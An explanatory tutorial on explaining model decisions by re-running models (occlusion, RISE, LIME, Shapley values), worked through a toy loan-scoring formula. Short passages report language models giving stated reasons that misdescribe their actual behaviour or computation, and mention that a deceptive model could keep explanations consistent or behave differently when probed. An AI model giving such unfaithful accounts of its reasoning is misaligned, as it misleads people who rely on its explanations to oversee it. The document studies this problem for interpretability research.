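# Explaining a model's decision by running the model many times: methods and their limits

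## What can be learned by running a model again

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that aims to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, rely on them or are affected by them. Some models need little explanation, because anyone can read a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted inputs and see how it produces its output. But a large neural network contains billions of numbers set by training, and nobody, including its developers, can tell from reading them why it refused a particular loan.

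One family of methods gets around this by running the model again instead of examining its internals. Someone changes part of the input, checks whether the output changes, repeats this with other changes, and uses the results to explain the original decision. These methods require only a way to submit inputs and read outputs, so they work on a model of any design, and outsiders can use them if the model's owner lets them submit inputs.

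One run of a trained model on one input is an *inference*. A lender's computer makes an inference when it scores an application. A *query* is an inference that someone makes to build an explanation, separate from the decision itself. The queries are used to produce a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account of the model's decision that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, put most explanation techniques in this group and warn that the account may not reflect the model's actual grounds for its decision. They also distinguish *local* explanations, which concern a single prediction, from *global* ones, which concern the model's behaviour in general. For example, a local explanation would address why the model refused a particular applicant, and a global one would address how it treats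 debt.

### A loan model small enough to print

Real credit models take in dozens of inputs, and the person looking for an explanation never sees the formula. A toy model with a known formula is more useful for judging methods, because a reader can check every explanation of it against the truth. The one used from here on has three inputs, each either 0 or 1:

- a = 1 if the applicant has an adequate income,
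- b = 1 if the applicant has low debt,
- c = 1 if the applicant has been in employment for a long time.

The score is 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.3ab, and the lender approves any application that scores 0.6 or more. Every applicant starts at 0.2. Adequate income adds 0.3 and low debt adds 0.1. The last term adds another 0.3, but only for applicants with both. Long employment has no effect.

The decision to be explained is the refusal of an applicant with an inadequate income, high debt and a long employment record (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1), who scores 0.2. The reference case, which was approved, has all three inputs at 1 and scores 0.9.

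| Adequate income (a) | Low debt (b) | Long employment (c) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Refused (the applicant) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Approved (the reference case) |

### Masks and baselines

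Many methods test what happens when part of the input is missing. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the explainer (the person or program that makes the queries) must put something else there. A *mask* lists a 1 for each part of the input to keep and a 0 for each part to replace. The *baseline* is the replacement, either a fixed value or a value drawn from a distribution. If x is the original input, x′ the baseline and m the mask, the explainer runs the model on m·x + (1 − m)·x′, computed position by position. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same operation using a set instead of a mask, where features in the set keep their values and all others revert to the reference input.

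The refused applicant is (0, 0, 1), and the baseline is the approved case, (1, 1, 1). The mask (0, 1, 1) replaces income with its baseline value and keeps the rest, which gives the input (1, 0, 1). A zero in the mask marks a feature to be replaced, unlike a zero in the table, which is a feature's value. Here, the mask's zero changes income from 0 to 1.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose the explainer had picked all zeros, a common default. The applicant's income and debt are already 0, so replacing them changes nothing, and employment has no effect anyway. Every query would return 0.2, and the explainer would conclude that no part of the application mattered. That conclusion is correct relative to the baseline, which represents someone with an inadequate income, high debt and a short employment record, but it is of no use to the applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026),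 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines: the population average, a draw from the training data, or one suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence. They conclude that every method for dividing credit among inputs relies on assumptions of this kind, and that anyone who publishes such a result should state them.

### One inference against several

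Running the model once gives the explainer an output, here the applicant's score of 0.2. The explainer can't tell from that score alone how income, debt or anything else affected it.

Someone with access to the inside of the model can also compute a gradient, the rate at which the score would change if each input moved by a tiny amount. If the loan formula accepts fractions, its gradient at the refused application is 0.3 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0 for employment. The value for employment is exactly right, but the gradient describes the slope only at that point. Extending those slopes to the reference case gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, whereas the true score there is 0.9. The missing 0.3 comes from the term that rewards income and low debt together, which is flat at the refused application and so adds nothing to the gradient there.

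Unlike a credit formula, a language model can give a reason in words, but that reason alone may not predict what the model will do when the input changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They presented OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a traffic dilemma in which carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to carry straight on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

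No amount of care in reading the first answer would have turned this up, because the stated principle is coherent and fits the choice. It took a second inference to bring out the conflict. (The comparison has its own weakness: each model answered each version once, and a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.)

Comparisons, then, are what extra inferences buy. A computer model is unusually well suited to them. Nobody can put the same loan officer back in the same state of mind with one line of the application altered, whereas a lender can do this with a stored model as often as it likes. From such comparisons an explainer can work out answers to three questions, which people tend to run together when they ask "why":

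- *How much did each input contribute?* The answer is an attribution, a number for each part of the input.
- *What change would have reversed the decision?* The answer is a counterfactual, an altered input on which the model decides the other way.
- *What was enough to fix the decision?* The answer is a sufficient condition, a set of input values that keeps the decision the same, almost always, whatever the other values are.

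An applicant who wants to try again next year mostly needs to know what change would have reversed the refusal. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of things to change should contain no false positives for such a person, since anyone who acts on a listed item has a right to expect the output to change. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions would rather have false positives than omissions. She can weed out false leads with some time and her knowledge of the field, but a real effect that the explanation omits stays hidden. The best explanation of a decision therefore depends on what someone means to do with it.

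All three answers concern the model. If queries establish that low income lowered the score, they establish a fact about the lender's formula. They do not establish whether people on low incomes default more often, or whether low income makes them default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better tools will not remove this limit. Even if a model predicts the outcomes perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly, neither fact shows whether the model reaches its outputs by the same process that produces the outcomes in the world. Testing that takes outside evidence, such as independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Their argument is about scientific models, but it applies equally to credit. The limit may not matter much to an applicant contesting a refusal, who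 wants a fact about the formula.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Employment had no effect on the lender's decision. Suppose the lender still writes to the refused applicant, "Your long employment record counted in your favour, but your income was too low." The first half of this explanation is false, but most readers would accept it because lenders commonly care about employment.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for judging explanations. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along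 with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that marks the "important" words in a text. When the model's output is correct, the system marks random content words, and when the output is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users soon learn to trust the model when the marking looks sensible, and they do better at their task. Yet every explanation is false, because the marked words had nothing to do with the output. The users have learned to recognize when the model is wrong, but they have learned nothing about its reasons. People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because they would already need to know how the model reasons, and then they would not need the explanation.

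The remaining evidence is indirect, and different tests rely on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation will be wrong somewhere because it is shorter than the thing it explains, so looking for a counterexample to every method is not very productive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

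### Faithful to what the model does, or to how it does it

The word "reasoning" in that definition could mean how the score depends on the application or the steps that compute the score. The difference matters for any method built on queries, as three programs illustrate. The first computes the loan formula above. The second stores the eight rows of the table and looks up the score. The third adds 0.2 for long employment at an early step and subtracts it at the end. All three give the same score for every possible application, so no query can reveal which steps a program uses. Employment has no effect on the score in any of them, but it would be false to say that employment plays no part in the third program's steps.

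*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) names the two standards. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its internal steps match the model's own. The paper takes the distinction from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which defines the stricter standard exactly. At each layer of the network, the intermediate values the explanation predicts should be close to those the network computes, over a stated range of inputs. Checking this requires examining the network's internal computations, the subject of mechanistic interpretability.

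The two standards would coincide if models with the same behaviour always reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of the field's tests rest on this assumption, which they stated without defending. The three loan programs are an artificial counterexample. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a natural one. Researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit exactly. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That account predicts the model's outputs very well, since carrying the 1 gives 95 here and the correct answer to every other sum the model gets right, but it misdescribes the computation. Anthropic cautions that its tool for examining the model captured only a fraction of the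 total computation, even on short prompts, and might introduce artefacts.

An explanation of the loan model that is faithful only to its behaviour omits nothing the applicant could care about. Eight queries cover every possible input, so an explanation that gets all eight right predicts every decision the model can make. Some researchers even want explanations to ignore a model's internals. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties by which they compare attribution methods; a method has it if it always gives identical attributions to two models that behave identically.

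Nobody can record a language model's output for every possible input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the behavioural approach as the study of input–output pairs from a finite test set, so two language models may agree on every input tested and differ on one that nobody tried. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point to this limit in tests that alter the input and check whether a model's answers still fit its stated reasons. They argue that this consistency is necessary for an explanation to be faithful to the model's inner workings, but not sufficient. Different parts of the network might produce the answer and the explanation, and a deceptive model could keep the two consistent.

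An explanation built from queries can therefore be behaviourally faithful over the range of inputs that the queries cover, but it should not be presented as faithful in the other sense.

### Replaying a past decision

So far we have assumed that the model does not change while the explainer queries it. Formal work tends to make the same assumption. For example, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) limits its general scheme to measures that assess a fixed model through its responses to chosen input comparisons. But a person who contests a decision from last spring cannot assume that the model is still the same. To explain that decision by running the model again, the explainer has to restore three things.

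A product name is not enough to identify the version of a model, because a provider can retrain or adjust the model and keep selling it under the same name.

An exact replay also requires the full input. For the loan formula, that is three digits. For a language model, it is everything the model received before it answered, only part of which the user typed. The rest may include hidden instructions from the company running the service, earlier turns of the conversation, or documents that a search tool fetched that day. If a bank used hidden instructions to make the model reject applicants without a guarantor, queries without those instructions will explain a decision the bank never made. The applicant usually has no copy of the instructions, so an exact replay needs the company's help.

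The last is the settings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language *model*, which only assigns probabilities to possible next words (or pieces of words), from the *system* around it, which picks the words and may add tools, automatic prompts or further models. Decisions come from the system. Even the toy lender has a system, since the formula produces a score and a separate rule approves the loan at 0.6. If the lender has since lowered that threshold to 0.5, a replay will produce the right scores but wrongly indicate that an adequate income alone would have got the applicant the loan. With a language model, the settings also control how random the choice of words is, so even a perfect replay may give a different result.

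If the provider has updated the model and kept no copy of the old one, new queries only show how the new model behaves. Running the original application again is a limited check for such a change. A different answer proves that something has changed or that chance played a part, but the same answer is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.3b + 0.3ab. The refused applicant still scores 0.2 and the reference case still scores 0.9. But under the old formula, adequate income alone would have raised the applicant's score to 0.5 and low debt alone to 0.3, while under the new one income alone gives 0.3 and low debt alone gives 0.5. An explainer who relied on the repeated scores would tell the applicant that debt was the bigger problem, when at the time of the refusal it was income.

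After a model is updated, a log of the input and score from the original decision can still refute an explanation that contradicts it, and the results of earlier queries are still evidence about the old model. But nobody can run new queries on the old model, and people usually know which queries to run only after a refusal.

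## Removing parts of the input and fitting a simple model to the results

### Replacing one part at a time

The simplest way to find out whether part of an input matters is to replace it and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with photographs, using a method called *occlusion*. They wanted to know whether an image classifier was recognizing the object in a picture or relying on the background. They moved a grey square across the picture, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct label. For one photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture was still visible.

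They also measured responses inside the network, which were not always strongest for the part of the image that most affected the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer came from lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Occlusion replaces one input at a time, so on the loan model it misses the 0.3 bonus for having both adequate income and low debt, as the gradient did. Replacing the refused applicant's income with that of the reference case raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and replacing only the debt raises it to 0.3. Those gains add up to 0.4, but replacing both together raises the score to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. An explainer who saw only the lender's decisions would see neither change make a difference, because neither alone reaches the threshold of 0.6.

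Starting from the approved case produces the opposite error. Removing only its adequate income lowers the model's output by 0.6, and removing only its low debt lowers it by 0.4. These drops total 1.0, although the two cases' outputs differ by only 0.7. Removing either one also removes the bonus for having both, so occlusion counts that bonus twice.

### Averaging over random masks

The remedy is to replace several parts at once, in many combinations. With three inputs, an explainer can try every combination. But a picture cut into a 7-by-7 grid has 2⁴⁹ combinations, more than 500 trillion, so the explainer has to sample them.

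Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used exactly such a grid. Their program keeps or drops each cell with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and darkens whatever the mask drops. It then queries the classifier on the result. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

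S(pixel) = E[ f(image × mask) | the mask keeps the pixel ]

When the masks have soft edges, the average is weighted. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the description as a plain average is exact only for masks of zeros and ones. The grid is coarse because masks that dropped pixels independently would need far more queries, and because slight changes to pixel values can change a classifier's score considerably. In one test, a classifier had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

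For the loan model, the average covers only four combinations of income and debt. The model returns 0.2 and 0.3 for the two queries that keep the applicant's income, so income gets 0.25. It returns 0.2 and 0.5 for the two that keep the applicant's debt, so debt gets 0.35. Employment gets 0.475, the average of all four scores. This is the highest number even though employment has no effect, because keeping the applicant's income or debt lowers the score and keeping the employment record doesn't. The numbers make sense only when compared with the overall average.

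Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes, and that running the model thousands of times per picture takes a lot of computation.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also query a model on random masks, but they use the results to fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that people can read in place of the complex one. Their method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works as follows:

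1. The explainer divides the input into parts that a person can recognize. In a text these are words. In an image they are *superpixels*, small patches of similar colour. In a table of numbers they are ranges, such as an income between 20,000 and 30,000.
2. The explainer draws random masks over those parts.
3. The explainer queries the model on each masked input and records the score.
4. Each query receives a weight, which is larger the closer the masked input is to the original.
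5. The explainer fits a linear model to the weighted results, allowing only a few parts to have non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the attribution.

In symbols, LIME looks within a family of readable models for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L measures how badly g reproduces f's scores around the original input, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the usual version g is linear, so g(z′) = w·z′, where z′ is a mask and w is the list of coefficients. The first term is then

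L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

with the sum running over the masked inputs z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance from the original input x. The number σ is the *kernel width*, and it sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. The penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

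One example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME attributed one of its decisions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers could check this explanation against web pages about the same two subjects, on which the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained after they had removed many words like "Posting" was right 69.0% of the time.

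They also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the words behind each decision were known, with at most ten used for any one review. With 15,000 queries per explanation, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. A procedure that removed one word at a time did poorly on decision trees, where a single change often leaves the output unchanged, much as in the loan model. These results are good evidence that LIME finds the right features, but not that its coefficients have the right size.

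"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test using a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies, trained on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 afterwards, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations helped people find one gross fault, which is easier than judging a model with subtle faults.

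Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of their method. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of superpixels will explain that label. Second, a linear surrogate may fit badly when the model is far from linear even near the original input. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the queries and showing it to the user.

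### The neighbourhood is part of the question

No linear surrogate can fit the loan model exactly, because of the bonus for having both features. Let u = 1 when a query uses the reference income and v = 1 when it uses the reference debt. The score is then 0.2 + 0.3u + 0.1v + 0.3uv, and the surrogate can only approximate the product uv with a linear function of u and v.

Suppose the explainer replaces each part independently with probability one half, and each replacement multiplies the query's weight by the same factor. Let q be the weighted share of queries in which a given feature takes its reference value. The best linear approximation of uv is then qu + qv − q², which gives the surrogate these values:

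- income coefficient: 0.3 + 0.3q
- debt coefficient: 0.1 + 0.3q
- constant: 0.2 − 0.3q²

The income coefficient is an average. Adequate income is worth 0.3 to someone with high debt and 0.6 to someone with low debt, and q determines how much the second figure counts. (LIME's own masks use 1 for a part that stays, which reverses the signs of the coefficients.)

| Weighting | q | Income | Low debt | Surrogate's score for the applicant (true score 0.2) | Surrogate's score with both replaced (true score 0.9) |
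|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | near 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Each replacement cuts the weight to a quarter | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| All queries equal | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.825 |

A very narrow weighting gives the same result as occlusion. With equal weights, the surrogate reflects the bonus, but it gets even the refused applicant's score wrong, predicting 0.125 instead of 0.2.

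With equal weights, LIME's coefficients can also be calculated from the averages used in the RISE calculation. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves that with equal weights and many queries, a part's coefficient is twice the difference between the average score when the part stays and the overall average. The coefficient is 2 × (0.25 − 0.475) = −0.45 for income and 2 × (0.35 − 0.475) = −0.25 for debt. These are the figures in the bottom row with the signs reversed.

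The fitted coefficients are also linked to gradients. The slope of the loan formula with respect to income is 0.3 + 0.3b, and averaging it over a neighbourhood gives the coefficient above. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that a version of LIME for continuous inputs gives, on average, the same answer as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

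Both 0.3 and 0.45 are correct figures for the gain from adequate income, but they measure different things. An applicant who cannot reduce the debt would gain 0.3. The figure of 0.45 is the average gain over a set of cases in which half have low debt, not the gain for any particular applicant. For occlusion and RISE as well as for LIME, the neighbourhood is one of the assumptions that Sarpong and Commey want published with the result. A lender who reports a coefficient without the kernel width has not fully specified what the coefficient measures.

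The width of the neighbourhood can even reverse a coefficient's sign. If the loan formula had a penalty of 0.3 for having both features instead of a bonus, the debt coefficient would be 0.1 − 0.3q. That is 0.1 in a very narrow neighbourhood and −0.05 with equal weights, so the same feature would appear to help in the first case and hurt in the second. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, saw such a reversal with a model trained on wine data, and they recommend a wide kernel. In the experiments in *OptiLIME* (2020), a wider kernel made repeated explanations more alike, but the surrogate fitted the model less closely.

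The coefficients also depend on how the explainer divides the input. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is fully lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1. With the same detector, if the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), so four superpixels get about an eighth each and total only about a half. They also note that an important superpixel may get a coefficient near zero if the replacement colour is close to its original colour.

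For tables of numbers, LIME's standard software splits each feature into four ranges and gives the same explanation, apart from random variation, to any two cases that fall in the same ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg ran it on a linear model with ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10, explaining a case near the middle. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four ranges per feature, but nearly all vanished with five, because LIME compared the middle range with ranges on either side that balanced out. Because of effects like these, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier theoretical analysis of LIME, concludes that readers should not give much weight to the coefficients' exact values.

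### Why repeated runs differ

Two runs of LIME on the same decision with the same settings can give different coefficients, even if the model always returns the same score for the same input. The cause is the random choice of masks. Suppose an explainer of the loan refusal can afford only three different queries about income and debt. The original application is one of them, and chance picks the other two:

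- Income alone and debt alone give coefficients of 0.3 for income and 0.1 for debt.
- Income alone and both together give 0.3 and 0.4.
- Debt alone and both together give 0.6 and 0.1.

In the second case, debt looks more important than income. If the formula had no bonus for having both, all three selections would give the same answer, so the variation here comes from fitting a straight-line model to scores that do not lie on a straight line. LIME for tables adds more variation because it also draws random values within each range.

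More queries reduce the variation, and the proofs give some idea of how many are enough. The number that Garreau and Mardaoui derive for images grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and rises steeply as the kernel narrows. *GLIME* (2023) has a bound for LIME that contains the factor 2^(4d) for d features, which for 20 features is about 10²⁴. Both numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In Garreau and Mardaoui's own experiments, runs of 1,000 queries came close to the values their theory predicted, so the bounds are of little help to someone deciding how many queries to pay for. (Proofs that explainers *need* many queries are a separate matter, which comes later.)

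A practical answer is to estimate the uncertainty from the queries themselves. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a hypothesis test based on the central limit theorem to determine how many queries a stable explanation needs. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) takes a Bayesian approach. Its method, BayesLIME, treats each score as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error, with smaller errors for masked inputs close to the original. It returns the same coefficients as LIME, each with a *credible interval*, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability such as 95%. In an example from a dataset of criminal defendants, the intervals overlapped so much after 100 queries that no feature stood out as the most important, but one did after 2,000 queries.

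The same calculation gives a number of queries. After a small first batch of S queries, the number still to make is approximately

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/Φ)²) − S

where s² is the surrogate's squared error on the first batch, π̄ is the average weight of those queries, W is the desired interval width and Φ depends on the chosen probability (1.96 for 95%). Halving the width takes four times as many queries in total. A model that the surrogate fits badly also needs more, and so does a narrow kernel, because it makes the average weight small.

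Slack and colleagues computed the intervals from 100 queries and checked how often they contained the value that LIME gave after 10,000. The 95% intervals did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time across datasets that included credit applications, photographs and handwritten digits. Pictures of the digit 4 needed between 200 and 5,000 extra queries at the loosest precision, and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. Using a fixed number for every picture would waste queries on some and leave others unreliable. The researchers also tried choosing the masks whose scores the surrogate was least certain about. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanation stabilized within about 200 queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random masks, though they put the general speed-up at a factor of two at most.

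This is convincing about sampling error, but the "true" values in the test are LIME's own values after many queries, so the intervals show how close a short run is to a long run with the same settings. On the loan model, one explainer with a very narrow kernel and another with equal weights could each make thousands of queries and report a tight interval for income, the first around 0.30 and the second around 0.45. Both intervals would be correct, yet they would not overlap. BayesLIME also reports a separate estimate of how well the surrogate fits, which would indicate to the second explainer that the loan model is not linear. Slack and colleagues say that their method can fail where LIME's straight-line approximation fails. They apply the same approach to KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME whose weights come from the theory of Shapley values.

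### From one decision to a whole population

Other methods use replacement to describe how a model behaves across a population. *Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The explainer takes a table of past cases with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each person receives someone else's value, and counts how many more mistakes the model makes.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants have both adequate income and low debt, the other half have neither, and the model predicts repayment perfectly. Shuffling income gives about half of the first group an inadequate income, which lowers their score to 0.3, and the model wrongly refuses them. The other group scores at most 0.5 and is still refused, so the error rate rises from zero to about 25%. Shuffling debt has the same effect, and shuffling employment has none. By this measure, income and debt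 are equally important, even though income has the larger weight in the formula. This is because the measure counts wrong decisions, and losing either feature leads to a refusal.

*Partial dependence* measures how the average score changes with a feature. The explainer sets every applicant's income to one value, averages the model's scores, and repeats this for other values. In the same population, the average is 0.7 with adequate income and 0.25 without it. The difference of 0.45 again equals 0.3 + 0.3q, but q is now the share of applicants with low debt.

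Both calculations rely on people who do not exist. Nobody in this population has an adequate income and high debt, or the reverse, yet the explainer queries the model about such people and averages in the answers. The loan formula handles them sensibly. A model trained on data has never seen anyone like them, and its scores for them may be arbitrary. LIME has the same weakness, since, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, its software for tables samples each feature independently and ignores any correlation between them. (The oddity of such queries also makes it possible to build a model that behaves differently when someone is explaining it, a problem for a later section.)

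*Accumulated local effects* avoid most of these unrealistic queries by making only small changes. The explainer divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each interval, it takes only the people whose real values lie there, changes that feature from the bottom of the interval to the top while keeping their other features the same, and averages the change in score. Adding up these averages from left to right gives a curve.

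For example, suppose income in the loan formula ranges from 0 to 1, with applicants spread evenly across that range, and that those below 0.5 have high debt and those above have low debt. Partial dependence gives a straight line, on which each extra 0.1 of income adds 0.045 to the score for everyone. Accumulated local effects give a line that bends at 0.5 and shows the amounts real applicants would gain from each extra 0.1, which are 0.03 below that point and 0.06 above it.

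The accumulated curve still needs to be read with care, because each part of its total rise of 0.45 comes from different people. A poor applicant whose income rose from 0 to 1 while the debt stayed high would gain only 0.3.

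## Dividing a score among the inputs with Shapley values

The refused applicant scored 0.2 and the reference case scored 0.9. Income and debt account for the whole 0.7 gap, but 0.3 of it is the bonus for having both, which belongs to neither alone. Occlusion missed the bonus or counted it twice, depending on its starting point, and how much of it LIME included depended on the kernel width. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same form in game theory, which was how to divide a group's earnings among its players when some of them earn more together than they would alone. Researchers now use his solution, the *Shapley value*, to divide a model's score among its inputs.

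### Averaging over every order

Start from the reference case and switch its features to the refused applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The order matters. If income goes first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and switching debt afterwards takes it only from 0.3 to 0.2. If debt goes first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and income then takes it from 0.5 to 0.2. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

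| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, employment | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Income, employment, debt | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Employment, income, debt | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Debt, income, employment | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Debt, employment, income | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Employment, debt, income | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.45** | **−0.25** | **0** |

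Every row adds up to −0.7, so the averages do too.

For the general formula, let N be the set of all d features. For any subset S, let v(S) be the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The function v is the *value function*. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the *marginal contribution* of i, the change in score when i joins the features in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, that fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the other two together. For income, this gives −0.6/3 − 0.3/6 − 0.6/6 − 0.3/3 = −0.45.

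LIME with equal weights also gave −0.45 and −0.25, but the two methods agree here only because the loan formula never combines more than two features. On Garreau and Mardaoui's detector of a fully lit shape, LIME gave each of the shape's four superpixels about an eighth, while the Shapley value of each is a quarter. Whatever order the superpixels are restored in, the output changes only when the last of these four is restored, and each of the four is last in a quarter of the orders.

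### The axioms

Shapley proved that his is the only rule that meets four conditions for every possible value function:

- *Completeness* (game theorists call it efficiency): the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference to be explained.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get equal values.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
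- *Linearity*: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The loan model shows why these conditions allow only one division of the score. Let p = 1 when income has the applicant's value and 0 otherwise, and define q the same way for debt. The score is then 0.9 − 0.6p − 0.4q + 0.3pq. Linearity lets us divide each term separately. Only income affects −0.6p, so dummy and completeness assign all of it to income. Likewise, debt gets all of −0.4q. Swapping p and q leaves the last term unchanged, so symmetry gives each input half of 0.3. Income's total is −0.6 + 0.15 = −0.45, and debt's is −0.4 + 0.15 = −0.25. Shapley's general proof splits any value function into terms in the same way.

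Two of these conditions are also standard properties for judging attribution methods of other kinds. A method is *complete* if, for every model f, input x and baseline distribution μ, its attributions satisfy

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ.

With a single baseline x′, the right-hand side is just f(x) − f(x′). A method is *linear* if the attributions for αf + βg are always α times those for f plus β times those for g. A lender that averages two models' scores could therefore average their attributions as well. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use the word in a narrower sense. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. (They prove that methods with both properties can do no better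 than guessing at some questions about a model, a result that belongs with the other proofs about limits.)

### Paying for 2ᵈ subsets

The formula requires a score for every subset of features: 8 for the loan model, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Averaging over 100 background cases instead of using one baseline takes 100 queries for each score.

One way to economize is to sample orders at random and average the changes. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found another way. They gave Shapley values for model predictions the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and showed that LIME's regression will produce them if the explainer chooses the right weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, follows LIME's steps but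 sets no limit on the number of non-zero coefficients, and it gives a mask that keeps k of the d features the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d.

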